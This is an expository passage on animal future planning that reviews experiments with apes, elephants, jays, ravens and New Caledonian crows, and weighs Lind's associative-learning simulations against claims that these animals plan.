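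Chimpanzees and orangutans can manage a delayed trade, so the earlier chimpanzees' failure doesn't mark a limit of the species. But Osvath and Persson acknowledge that the apes may not connect choosing the strip with trading it later. An ape might take the strip because training had made it attractive, then hand it over because a person asks and it remembers having one. Osvath and Persson's delay was a quarter as long as Dufour and Sterck's, although they argue that the exact length matters little once it exceeds short-term memory. Their apes' daily experience of trading with keepers seems a more likely reason for the difference in results, but nobody knows enough about the earlier chimpanzees' background to compare.

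Brown capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed the same kind of exchange task in a 2012 study by Bourjade and colleagues. In another study, long-tailed macaques saved tools only after extensive training. Osvath and Persson think that monkeys may differ from great apes in how they prepare for the future. There is reason for caution, though, because one failed experiment once seemed to show a similar limitation in chimpanzees.

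### Stones before the visitors arrive

Outside these experiments, the best-known case of apparent planning in an ape is that of Santino, a chimpanzee also kept at Furuvik. He began throwing stones at visitors soon after he became the dominant male of his group. Staff kept the compound clear of loose objects, so he collected stones from the surrounding moat, mostly early in the day before any visitors came. He left them singly or in piles on the shore facing the public and threw them later. He also broke pieces off frost-damaged concrete rocks in the compound and made them into discs.

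Three zoo workers observed this over about ten years, and Osvath published the case in 2009. Because Santino was calm while he gathered and made his ammunition but highly agitated when he threw it, Osvath concluded that he was preparing for a state he was not yet in, contrary to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. In 2012 Osvath and Karvonen published another paper on stone throwing, which Osvath and Persson cite as evidence that a chimpanzee can even plan a deception.

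Suddendorf and Corballis accept that behaviour of this kind would normally point to planning for a future state of mind, but they object that nobody knows how it began. It could conceivably have begun without foresight. When Santino threw stones, people hurried away, much as other chimpanzees do when a dominant male displays. Their retreat was presumably rewarding, and stones lying on that shore may have become rewarding themselves. The concrete discs are harder to explain this way, because he had nothing to throw until he had broken a piece loose, though he could have learned this one step at a time too.

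Roberts and Feeney objected that Santino stored no stones in the season when the zoo had no visitors. They argued that if he had foreseen the spring opening, he should have built up a large store for it. Osvath replied that staff cleaned the compound every day. A winter stockpile would not have lasted, so its absence is not evidence against planning. The absence doesn't support planning either, because a habit that depended on seeing visitors each day would also lapse in winter.

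Few experiments have tested whether apes plan for needs they do not feel at the moment. In a small pilot study, Osvath rewarded an orangutan with as much fruit soup as experienced keepers had found he could drink before he was full. The orangutan needed a hose to drink the soup, which appeared three times a day outside one of two enclosures, and he could not tell which would be next. In the successful trial, he kept the hose with him for three days, including overnight. The researchers stopped then because he was taking in too many calories.

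The ape may have kept the hose after drinking his fill because he expected to want soup again, or because he had just used it to get soup. One successful trial with one animal is not enough to tell which.

Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts tried another approach with squirrel monkeys in 2006. The monkeys could take a large or a small amount of food that would make them thirsty. Water returned 30 minutes after they took the small amount and 180 minutes after they took the large one. The monkeys came to choose the small amount, but rats kept choosing the large one. Suddendorf and Corballis noted that the monkeys' preference changed gradually over many trials, which suggests that they were learning from earlier bouts of thirst. When other researchers tried the task with rhesus monkeys, the monkeys switched to the small amount only once water followed it within a minute.

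### Getting to the figs first

Carel van Schaik, an anthropologist, told Science News that wild male orangutans often give long calls that indicate where they will travel a couple of hours later. He suggested that the orangutans may at least plan their afternoons.

Janmaat and colleagues looked for evidence of planning in wild chimpanzees by following five females for 275 days and recording where they slept, when they set off in the morning and what they ate for breakfast. According to Thom and Clayton's (2015) summary in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, the chimpanzees left their nests earlier when competition for the breakfast fruit was stronger, even after the researchers accounted for temperature and other factors. They were also more likely to have nested on the way to their breakfast site the night before if they were going to eat figs, which stay on the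 trees for less time than other fruit.

A chimpanzee that chooses where to sleep based on what it will eat the next morning seems to be comparing future states. Janmaat and colleagues argue that chimpanzees weigh the risk of meeting predators if they leave before dawn against the risk of finding the tree stripped of fruit if they leave later. Few laboratory tests involve such a trade-off.

Thom and Clayton find the evidence intriguing but do not think it rules out learned associations between times and places. Janmaat and colleagues counted only the first visit to each breakfast tree, which rules out learning about that tree during the study. But the females were adults with years of experience of the forest before anyone began to follow them. A chimpanzee could have learned that she gets more food by going to figs early, and could act on this every morning without thinking about rivals.

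Thom and Clayton suggest distinguishing planning from a fixed routine by seeing what a chimpanzee does when something delays its departure. An animal following a routine would still go to the original tree. If the chimpanzee instead heads for a different tree, one less likely to be empty by the time it arrives, it has worked out the consequence of the delay. They add that even this result would not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the chimpanzee presumably wants food when it sets out.

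### One reward, two ways out

In all these cases, an ape can succeed by preparing for a single outcome, but planning often involves preparing for more than one. For example, someone who packs both sunglasses and a raincoat is preparing for two kinds of weather that will not happen together.

Redshaw and Suddendorf devised a simple test of planning ahead in 2016. An experimenter drops a reward into the top of a tube that forks into two openings at the bottom. The subject cannot know which opening the reward will come out of, but can be sure of catching it by holding a hand under each. After watching how the tube worked, four-year-old children covered both openings immediately and kept doing so. Two-year-olds and great apes covered only one, as if trying to guess the right side.

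The apes' behaviour could mean that they can represent only one possible future at a time, or that they are satisfied with catching the reward half the time. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* that later studies on great apes and other primates, some using different methods, have produced mixed results. It is therefore far from established that apes are generally unable to represent two possible futures at once.

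Hope and colleagues gave the test to 12 elephants aged 4 to 58 at the National Elephant Institute in Thailand. The openings were close enough together for an elephant to cover both with its one trunk by curling it underneath in a scoop. Because elephants rely heavily on smell, the researchers had them discover the solution through repeated trials rather than by watching. Most had about 180 trials alone and at least as many in pairs.

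Only one elephant, a 16-year-old female called Nammei, regularly covered both openings, and the researchers gave her extra trials to investigate. She did so in 89 of the 299 trials she did alone, or about 30%. No other elephant did so in more than eight trials. Four of the 12 never did it, alone or with a partner. The researchers had thought that competition might encourage an elephant to cover both openings and keep all the food for itself, but Nammei did it in only 16 of 252 trials with a partner.

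Nammei's performance is weak evidence that one elephant in 12 can plan for two possible outcomes. A subject that understands the problem should cover both openings nearly every time, as the four-year-olds did, and Nammei usually didn't. An elephant may also cover both openings by chance, which is why Hope and colleagues looked for consistency. Always covering the same side is also weak evidence that an elephant can't plan this way, because it gets half the food with less effort and may know that the food could come out of either opening. All the elephants had also practised on a straight tube with a single opening, which may have taught them to hold the trunk in one place.

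Failures in other tasks have turned out to result from how the task was set up. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, recall that gibbons once seemed much worse than other apes at using a stick to pull in food. Gibbons live mainly in trees, and the shape of their hands makes it difficult for them to pick things up from the ground. When the objects were at shoulder height, they did as well as the other apes, so their earlier failures were not evidence of a poor grasp of cause and effect, as researchers might have thought. Boyle and Brown conclude that failure is evidence of a missing ability only if the animal would have used the ability if it had it. Dunja's trades don't meet that condition, and the elephants' failures may not either, because an elephant has only one trunk.

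*What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning* (Martin-Ordas, 2020) tested four- and five-year-olds and young adults on a problem adapted from one that wild chimpanzees encounter, in which getting a reward takes two tools. The adults got the reward, and more five-year-olds than four-year-olds did. But both children and adults had trouble selecting both tools before they had started using either. An ape that made the same mistake in a planning experiment would fail, although the adults who made it can certainly plan.

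## Do jays, ravens and crows plan ahead?

Jays, ravens and crows belong to the corvid family, whose ancestors separated from those of mammals about 320 million years ago. If they plan, the ability probably evolved separately from any planning in apes. Most corvids hide food and come back for it later, which biologists call caching. Eurasian jays survive the winter mainly on food they hid the season before.

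Jays, ravens and crows are convenient to study because they already store food for later, so an experimenter only has to find out how they choose what to store and where. But the results are hard to interpret because the urge to hide food is largely inherited, as it is in squirrels. Any evidence of planning has to come from details of their caching that the urge doesn't determine.

### What a jay remembers about a hidden worm

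A bird that plans where to hide food needs some memory of what happened in each place before. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested this kind of memory in California scrub-jays in 1998 (described in *Time in mind*, Pendleton and Clayton, 2026). The jays hid wax worms and peanuts and came back either 4 hours or 124 hours later. One group had learned that worms go bad over the longer interval. These birds looked for worms after 4 hours, but most looked for peanuts after 124 hours. Another group had only ever found fresh worms, and most of those birds looked for worms after both intervals. The researchers had removed all the food before the birds searched, so smell could not guide them.

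A later experiment by the same laboratory resembles the devaluation test. Scrub-jays learned that hidden crickets were still good after one day but spoiled after four. They then hid crickets and peanuts in a tray. Before returning to it, they learned from food hidden elsewhere whether crickets were still good after three days. Back at the tray, the birds that had found fresh crickets searched for crickets, and those that had found spoiled ones searched for peanuts. A value attached only to the tray's hiding places could not have changed in the meantime, so the jays must have combined their memory of the tray with what they had since learned about crickets.

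This is good evidence of goal-directed control. But a hungry jay looking for food it has hidden is meeting a present need. It is harder to tell whether jays hide food with a later need in mind.

### Breakfast in one of two rooms

Caroline Raby, Clayton and colleagues tested this in 2007 with eight scrub-jays. For six days, each bird spent its mornings in one of two compartments. One compartment always had food for the first two hours and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could eat it but not hide it. On the sixth evening, the researchers gave the birds whole food items and let them into both compartments.

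According to Pendleton and Clayton, the jays hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. If the birds had no preference, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in fifty. This is fairly good evidence for a study of eight birds, but it isn't overwhelming.

The birds were tested only once, which matters more than the exact numbers. No bird had hidden food in these compartments before or found any there in the morning, so none had been rewarded for choosing the right one.

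A second experiment makes it unlikely that the jays hid more food in the compartment without breakfast because they had come to feel hungry there. This time the jays got breakfast in both compartments, peanuts in one and kibble in the other, so neither was linked with hunger. When they could hide both foods in the evening, they put more of each in the compartment where it had not been served.

These results impressed even sceptical researchers. Thomas Suddendorf, who had criticised earlier work on other animals, told Milius in *Bird Plans* that this was the first test of animal planning "to make a strong case". He and Clayton both said it didn't show that jays imagine the future as people do. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News Explores in *A meal plan for birds* that these were the first tests in any animal to meet the definition of planning. She also suggested the most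 direct alternative to planning as an explanation for the results.

### Hiding food that the bird doesn't want yet

An experimenter can test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis by letting a bird eat one food until it loses interest in it, as with the mice in the devaluation test. Suppose a jay is full of peanuts when it hides food, but will be full of a second food when it comes back for what it hid. It should hide the second food if its present appetite guides it, and peanuts if it anticipates what it will want.

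*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) summarises two experiments of this kind. Correia and colleagues (2007) compared different groups of scrub-jays, while Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, compared the same Eurasian jays under different conditions. Both reported that the birds favoured the food they would need later, even when they had little desire for it at the time.

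Cheke and Clayton's version is more demanding because the jays had to provide for two different future desires. A bird that had merely come to prefer one food overall would fail to provide for one of them.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis did not accept the scrub-jay result, objecting that the jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. Whether the birds showed a preference depends on the comparison, because one group can hide more peanuts than another group does and still not hide more peanuts than kibble. A bird that fully foresaw its own appetite ought to hide more peanuts on both comparisons.

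Another problem with the satiety experiments is that the birds hid and retrieved food several times, so by the second round they had already experienced coming back to each kind of food.

### Two explanations without foresight

According to the mnemonic association hypothesis, a jay that digs up a peanut when it wants peanuts remembers hiding it there. The good result makes the remembered action more attractive, so the bird repeats it. This takes an excellent memory, since the bird may have hidden the peanut many hours earlier, but it doesn't involve considering what the bird will want tomorrow. The process could explain both satiety experiments, as well as why scrub-jays learn to stop hiding a food that has always gone bad by the time they retrieve it.

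It can't explain what Raby's jays did, because they hid food only once and had no earlier success to remember.

Shettleworth's compensatory caching hypothesis can explain that case. It holds that jays tend to hide a food in places where they have not usually found it. A jay following this rule would put peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment, and would put most of its food in the compartment that had been empty. It would choose based on what it had found in each compartment before, without any expectation about the next morning.

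Amodio and colleagues sketch how such a rule could work. The bird gives each place a weight for each food, and hides more of the food where the weight is higher. Three unfamiliar places A, B and C start out equal. If the bird then finds peanuts in A, the weight of A for peanuts drops below the other two:

weight of A < weight of B = weight of C

The next peanuts therefore go mostly to B and C. No step refers to the future, although the food supply becomes more even.

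Natural selection might favour this tendency because, as Shettleworth points out, an animal that spreads each type of food widely loses less to a thief that steals only one type. Wild American crows feeding at walnut trees carry the nuts up to two kilometres away before hiding them, and observers never saw them hide any close to the trees. The rule is also no more sophisticated than what Baerends found in his wasps, which adjusted the food they brought according to what they had seen in the nest.

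Each hypothesis explains only some of the caching experiments, but together they explain all the positive results that Amodio and colleagues review. Planning has only a small advantage as a single explanation for everything, because the two processes could easily exist in the same bird.

### Making the past and the future disagree

In Raby's experiments, the breakfast in a given compartment never changed. Whatever food had been missing there would also be missing the next morning, so planning and compensation led to the same choice. Amodio and colleagues designed their experiments so that the two would lead to opposite choices.

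Each morning for nine days, researchers let Eurasian jays into one of three compartments, in rotation. The food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. For a bird that started with peanuts, the schedule was as follows.

| Compartment | Food on its three days | Food due on its next day | A planner should hide | A compensator should hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (days 1, 4, 7) | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |
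| Second (days 2, 5, 8) | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |
| Third (days 3, 6, 9) | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |

About three hours after the ninth session, each bird got 25 peanuts and 25 macadamia halves and could hide them in any compartment. The researchers also allowed for the possibility that a bird would plan only for the next morning and so use just the first compartment.

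Six jays took the test. One hid nothing and another hid a single nut. A third, Caracas, hid no macadamias but hid 28 peanuts, spread almost evenly over the three compartments.

Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of where the birds put their food and calculated how probable each one was given the results. A model in which each bird had its own favourite food and the compartment made no difference had a probability of 0.997. The best planning model had a probability of 0.0014, and the best compensation model 0.00001. Planning ranked above compensation only because of one bird, Lisbon, who hid seven items exactly where a planner should. Without him, compensation was more probable than planning, but both were still far less probable than the favourite-food model.

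The researchers ran a second experiment with only one food, which was either there or not, in case the first had required the birds to keep track of too much. An even spread across the compartments was again the most probable model, at 0.72, followed by compensation at 0.16 and planning at 0.002. Three of the six birds at least roughly fitted the compensation model. The other three divided their food almost equally, and one of them hid nine, eight and eight items.

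Eurasian jays may still be able to plan. The three-day rotation and two-day alternation combined into a pattern that repeated every six days, and the birds had seen it only one and a half times. A jay that hadn't learned the pattern couldn't plan for it, however good its foresight, and would have had no reason to favour any compartment. The sessions also lasted only 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's experiments. Wild jays are also unlikely to find places where a food is available only every other day.

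Compensation requires only a rough count of past meals, but the counts differed by only two to one. Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that, with one test per bird, they could rule out only very large effects of either kind.

### The opposite result in Canada jays

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) stays closer to Raby's test and raises more doubt about the original finding. It used a procedure that had given evidence of planning in scrub-jays, but the Canada jays put their food where food was usually available, the reverse of what the scrub-jays did.

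This result counts against compensation as much as against planning, since a compensating bird should also favour the empty place. Canada jays may differ from scrub-jays in how they choose hiding places. The 2007 result may also have been partly due to chance, which a study of another species can't settle. Amodio and colleagues called for Raby's experiments and their own to be repeated, each in its original species.

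The evidence on how jays protect their food from thieves is similarly mixed. Pendleton and Clayton report that scrub-jays moved about two items after another bird had watched them hide food, and almost none after they had hidden it in private. Eurasian jays also seemed to hide food differently when others were present, but later work did not reproduce those findings, according to *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding of information*.

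Clayton co-authored Raby's study and both satiety experiments, so much of the positive evidence on caching comes from one research group. She also co-authored Amodio's study, which found no support for planning, so the group has been willing to publish results that don't support its own conclusions. But a result this important should rest on more than eight birds in one laboratory, and the scrub-jay findings are best treated as suggestive.

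### Ravens with stones and tokens

Caching experiments can't show whether a bird can plan for anything besides stored food. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore tested ravens on tool use and bartering in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

Five hand-raised adults took part, with four in each task. One male missed the tool task because he was too afraid of the apparatus, and one female missed the bartering task because she had not been trained to barter.

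In the tool task, a raven had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size released a reward from a box, and it could also find out that some other objects did not. The next day it saw the box with the reward inside but had no stone, then watched the researchers take the box away. An hour later, in another place, it could choose one of four objects from a tray. The researchers brought the box back 15 minutes after that.

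In the bartering task, ravens first practised exchanging a particular token for food 35 times. Then, when they had no token, they met the experimenter who wanted one. An hour later, a different person offered them three trays in a row, each holding the token and three other objects. A raven could therefore collect three tokens in each trial and trade them all when the first experimenter returned.

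Kabadayi and Osvath then lengthened the delay to 17 hours, including a night. In another test, with a 15-minute delay, they added a piece of food to the tray that the raven could eat at once. The ravens valued this food less than the later reward, but they took it every time when the tray held no tool or token. Finally, the researchers kept the food on the tray but let the ravens use the tool or token almost immediately. The birds' combined choices were as follows.

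| Test | Chose the tool | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Almost no delay, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

After the 15-minute delay without food on the tray, the ravens exchanged only about 78% of the tokens they had picked. In the tool task, one female worked out in her ninth trial how to open the box without a stone, so she took no part in the later tool tests.

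Guessing would give one right choice in four, so it does not explain the ravens' results. The first trials are more informative than the totals because the birds had not yet experienced the delay. All four ravens in each task chose the right object on their first trial, and in six of these eight cases the raven later used it. So the birds did not learn to choose correctly during the test. They could still have learned it in training, where the stone or the token was the only object on the tray that had ever brought them food.

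Kabadayi and Osvath answer this objection by comparing the last two rows of the table. They argue that a tool valued for itself should be equally attractive whether the raven can use it in 15 minutes or straight away. But the ravens passed up the food about 73% of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes to use the tool, and every time when they could use it almost immediately.

This rules out a fixed preference for the tool over food, but it may not rule out a learned value that changes with the situation. When there was almost no delay, the ravens walked past the box or the experimenter on their way to the tray, which could have reminded them of the better reward just before they chose. Critics have argued that learned values can explain the other results too.

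Waiting for a better reward is also not unusual for these birds. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes experiments in which carrion crows and ravens waited several minutes for one. Such patience helps with planning, but an animal can wait for a reward without choosing any action to prepare for it.

The tasks are closer to caching than they first appear, because the ravens kept their stones and tokens by hiding them, as they would hide food. An inherited tendency to hide things may have helped them keep the right object, though it does not explain why they picked it. Chimpanzees given similar tests do not have this tendency.

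Kabadayi and Osvath report that their ravens did at least as well as apes in tool tasks and better in bartering. But the ravens had 35 training trials in trading, many more than the apes at Furuvik, which is one reason to be cautious about claims that ravens do better than apes.

The experiment also provides little evidence for or against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the ravens presumably already wanted the reward when they chose the tool, much as apes want grapes throughout a spoon test. Only the satiety experiments with jays create a conflict between present and future desires, and those involve caching.

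### When every tool is sometimes the right one

Researchers can control for learned value by offering several tools that have all earned the animal food. Dickerson's token test did this with children, and *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) did it with crows. The crow team included Clayton and Suddendorf, who had disagreed about earlier studies, and the team registered its study plan before running the experiment.

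New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild, and Boyle and Brown mention that some have solved problems that required three tools in sequence. Boeckle and colleagues trained their crows to use three devices, each with a different tool. A stick got meat out of a horizontal tube, a stone dropped into a box made a platform collapse and release food, and a hook dropped into a slot worked a dispenser. The stone and hook tasks were not natural skills, because no one has seen wild crows use stones as tools and the crows used the hook only as an object to drop into the slot.

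The crows then learned the test procedure. A crow spent a minute looking at one of the devices with food inside, then moved to the compartment next door, where it could no longer see the device. Five minutes later it could choose one of five items: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after choosing, it could take its choice back to the device.

During this training, the device was always the tube. In some trials the tube held meat, which crows like much better than apple, so the crow did best to take the stick. In others the tube held only apple and there was meat among the five choices, so the crow did best to take the meat. A crow therefore could not succeed by always taking the stick, and had to pay attention to what it had seen next door.

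The test alternated between the platform box and the dispenser, with five trials of each. The stone was the right tool for one and the hook for the other. The stick, which had brought the crows the most food in the experiment, was always wrong. If the crows simply chose the tool with the best record, they would take the stick every time and fail all ten trials.

Nine crows began training. Three did not learn to use the tools well enough, and two more did not learn the sequence. Of the four that took the test, one scored 9 out of 10, two scored 7 and one scored 3. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would get 2 right on average.

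The scores also need to be compared with strategies other than random choice. A crow that always took the stone, or always took the hook, would score 5, and all three successful crows did better. A harder comparison is with a crow that notices only that the device is not the tube, rules out the stick, and guesses between the stone and the hook. It would score 7 or more about one time in six, but 9 or more only about one time in a hundred. The best crow's score is therefore much stronger evidence than either of the 7s on its own.

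Boeckle and colleagues caution that they tested very few birds and that the three that passed were all female. None of the crows took the ball or the apple, possibly because they had learned during training to ignore them, which would leave only three real options. The researchers recalculated the results using a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, and the same three crows still passed. They suggest that future studies use a different low-value food in the test or include a condition in which the ball is the best choice.

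They also say they can't completely rule out associative learning, although they think it unlikely. The crows had never gone through this sequence of events with either apparatus, but they had already learned to use the stone with the platform box and the hook with the dispenser. Seeing the platform box might have reminded a crow of the stone, and the crow might then have picked the stone five minutes later without thinking about what it would do with it.

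To test this, Boeckle and colleagues propose showing the crow the box, then removing or destroying it while the crow watches. A crow that takes the stone only because the box reminded it of stones should still take it, whereas a crow that is preparing to use the box should see that the stone is now useless and take the apple instead.

This would be a good control because it changes what the tool can achieve without changing its history of reward, much as the devaluation test changes what a reward is worth. It would not satisfy Hoerl and McCormack, who could say that the crow had only updated its picture of what is next door now. But a crow that switched to the apple would have chosen based on what it could still gain from each object, which is most of what planning requires.

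## Can associative learning explain the animal results?

In nearly every experiment on planning in apes and corvids, the animal had already earned food with the right object before the test began. Sceptics therefore suspect conditioned reinforcement, the process by which something that reliably precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. In Lind's example, a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn new behaviour that brings it only another click. A raven might pick up a stone for much the same reason, without thinking about what it will do with the stone later.

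Lind, who studies animal behaviour at Stockholm University, expressed this suspicion in equations. He then simulated two of the best-known experiments, Mulcahy and Call's with bonobos and orangutans and Kabadayi and Osvath's with ravens.

### How a stone becomes worth taking

Lind's model combines two kinds of learning that most animals have. In instrumental learning, an animal learns which actions lead to rewards. In Pavlovian learning, it learns the value of a stimulus from what tends to follow it.

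The model stores a number for each. The value *v* belongs to an action towards a stimulus, such as picking up a stone. The value *w* belongs to a stimulus itself, such as the sight of the box that the stone opens. There is also an inborn value *u*, which is high for food and zero for a stone or a box. Suppose an animal meets stimulus S, performs action B and so arrives at a new stimulus, S′. Both stored values then move towards the total value of S′:

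new v(S, B) = v(S, B) + α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

new w(S) = w(S) + α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here α is the learning rate. The first equation is the model-free rule from the two-food example, with w(S′) added to the reward. This addition lets an action gain value by leading to something that usually comes before food.

A third equation turns values into choices:

probability of B = e^(β × v(S, B)) ÷ the sum of e^(β × v) over all available actions

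The number β sets how closely the animal follows its stored values. When β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and when β is high, it nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Lind set β to 1.

In the raven experiment, the bird sees a stone, takes it, reaches the box, drops the stone in and gets food. Lind gave this food a value of 6 and the smaller reward on the tray a value of 2. He set the learning rate at 0.2 and started every action at a *v* of 1. He also subtracted a small amount for each action. This example leaves that out to keep the arithmetic simple, and assumes that the raven completes the whole sequence every time.

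On the first trial, taking the stone leads to a box whose value is still 0, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.80. Using the stone then leads to food, which raises the value of the box to 0.2 × 6 = 1.20. On the second trial, the box is already worth 1.20, so the value of taking the stone becomes 0.80 + 0.2 × (1.20 − 0.80) = 0.88. The last column of the table shows the result for a learner without *w*.

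| Trial | Value of the box (*w*) afterwards | Value of taking the stone (*v*) afterwards | The same value without *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.54 | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4.43 | 2.33 | 0.26 |

On the sixth trial, the value of taking the stone passes 2, the most that taking the small reward can be worth. If these are the only two options, the simulated raven now chooses the stone 58% of the time. With further practice the value approaches 6, and about 98% of the time the raven chooses the stone, which it can't eat, over food it could eat at once.

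Without *w*, the learner still learns to drop a stone into the box, because food follows immediately. But taking the stone leads only to the sight of the box, which has no value of its own and so can't reinforce taking the stone. When Lind ran the simulations without *w*, the learners did not come to favour the right tool, and they took the small reward more and more often.

Lind thinks researchers often test only the simplest form of associative learning and then reject associative learning altogether. An experiment that rules out a learner without *w* may not rule out one with *w*.

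Long delays aren't much of a problem for the model either. Lind represented each minute of waiting as a step in which the animal encountered only background stimuli, and the stored values are long-term memories that waiting does not erase. He compares the ravens to a dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket for a treat and doesn't forget the trick overnight. Success after a 17-hour delay is therefore only weak evidence against a learned liking for the stone, though it is good evidence that the raven isn't responding to a box it can see.

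### How well the simulations fit

Lind used the same learning rate and β throughout and simulated 500 animals for each experiment. The simulated animals chose the right objects more often than chance in both studies. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the two tests with the plastic pipe and got worse when the tool changed to a hook.

The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes, though the two did not differ in intelligence. The ravens had more training overall and had a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. If a raven completes the token sequence 35 times, the value of taking the token reaches 5.98. Five unrewarded experiences with a useless object lower the value of taking it from 1 to 0.33. The apes had no such experience before their test.

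The most interesting match is in the tests with food on the tray. The ravens chose the tool or token less often when they had to wait to use it, and Kabadayi and Osvath had argued from this that the birds did not simply value the object for itself. The simulated ravens showed a similar pattern in the tool task, although the simulation did not represent how far away the reward was. Lind explains that in the delayed tests, only every second choice of the right object led to a reward. Without the delay, every choice could lead to a reward, so the object's value rose.

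If the real ravens had needed to learn that the delay was gone, they should have started the final test at about their earlier success rate. Instead, all of them chose correctly from the first trial. This gives Kabadayi and Osvath only weak support, because there were just three first trials with the tool and four with the token. At each bird's earlier rate, all seven choices would have been right about one time in ten. The overnight test, held in between, had also rewarded the right objects again.

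The simulations fit less well elsewhere, underestimating how often the ravens chose the tool. Lind suggests the real birds had an advantage because people had raised them and they already knew many objects, experimental set-ups and rewards, whereas the simulated birds started with no experience. This is plausible, but nobody measured how much that background helped, and an unmeasured advantage could explain almost any shortfall.

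The mismatch with the token results seems more serious. After so much training, the simulated ravens almost never took the small reward instead of the token, but the real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials. The real ravens behaved as though a reward 15 minutes away was worth less than one they could have now, and the two learning equations don't reduce a reward's value for delay. A modeller could add a discount for delay and the model would still be associative, but the discount would be another number to adjust after seeing the results.

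The same problem arises with Mulcahy and Call's control test, where the simulated apes carried the hook back more often than the real ones. Lind points out that a higher penalty for carrying it would narrow the gap. Because the model can be adjusted so freely, the result is only weak evidence against it and doesn't support it.

Lind had to guess several of the numbers in his simulations. Kabadayi and Osvath did not measure how much more their ravens liked the large reward than the small one, so he assumed values of 6 and 2. The figure of five experiences with the useless objects is also an assumption. He also compared averages, which hide the wide variation among individual apes' scores in Mulcahy and Call's study. The simulations are best read as showing that conditioned reinforcement can produce the general pattern of results, because they are not precise enough to show that it did.

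### The dispute over the ravens

Lind joined an argument that began soon after the raven study appeared. In 2017 Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf questioned whether the ravens had planned, and Lind counts them among the critics who attribute the results to associative learning. Boeckle and colleagues mention another criticism of the study, that the ravens did not have to pay attention to which problem was coming because the tool task always required the same stone.

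Kabadayi and Osvath had already cited the ravens' correct first choices as evidence against habit. These choices rule out learning during the test, but not beforehand. Lind counts at least eight training trials with the stone. After eight complete sequences, his equations give a value of 3.15 for taking the stone and 0.33 for taking a useless object, so an associative learner would usually get its first choice right too.

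Osvath and Kabadayi replied to the critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). According to Lind, they defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures one cannot currently perceive, in areas where one has no predisposition. The ravens meet this definition fairly easily, since the box was out of sight and ravens are not naturally predisposed to use tools or barter.

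But the definition covers only what an animal manages to do, and the critics were asking how it does it. A raven could satisfy the definition either by imagining the box or by reaching for the most valuable thing on the tray, so the two sides can agree on every result and still disagree about whether the ravens planned.

Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, agreed with the critics that the study does not demonstrate planning and called for experiments that explicitly test the alternatives. He seems to be right on the evidence from the ravens alone. The strongest argument against a learned value was that the ravens' choices changed when the delay was removed, and Lind's model reproduces the main part of that change.

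Some researchers doubt that association can explain everything birds do. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird cognition, describes chicks that find their way around a barrier without prior experience, even though they must first move away from what they want. Learned values can't explain this success, because it comes before any learning. Still, the review lists planning in ravens among the disputed cases, and the chicks' success is little evidence of why a raven picks up a stone.

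### Two objects that both worked

Dickerson's sticker-machine test, in which two tokens had both earned rewards, is directly relevant to the sceptics' explanation. The University of St Andrews' *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?* reports that the four-year-olds were just as likely to take the useless token as the useful one.

Forgetting does not seem to explain this. Boeckle and colleagues note that the children under five could clearly remember which problem they had seen. Amanda Seed, one of the researchers, thought that an object's past value might matter more to four-year-olds than what they could do with it next.

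Four-year-olds usually pass the ordinary spoon test, in which only one object has ever been useful. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that children of that age can imagine the future and act on it, but Atance (2023) writes that recent data and theory challenge this assumption. If many four-year-olds pass only because one object stands out, the test can give a false positive. An ape or a raven might pass for the same reason.

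Association doesn't seem to explain all of the children's earlier results. *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function* describes studies in which three-year-olds picked the right tool for an immediate problem but failed when they would need it later. A lasting preference for a tool that had worked should have helped them in both cases. Passing the ordinary test therefore seems to require some memory of the problem as well, even if it doesn't require foresight.

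The two-object test shows how learned value can influence children's choices, but a young child may fail where an adult raven would succeed, so the test doesn't show how apes and ravens made their choices. The experiment with New Caledonian crows comes closest to an equivalent test in animals, because the stick, the stone and the hook had all earned the crows food.

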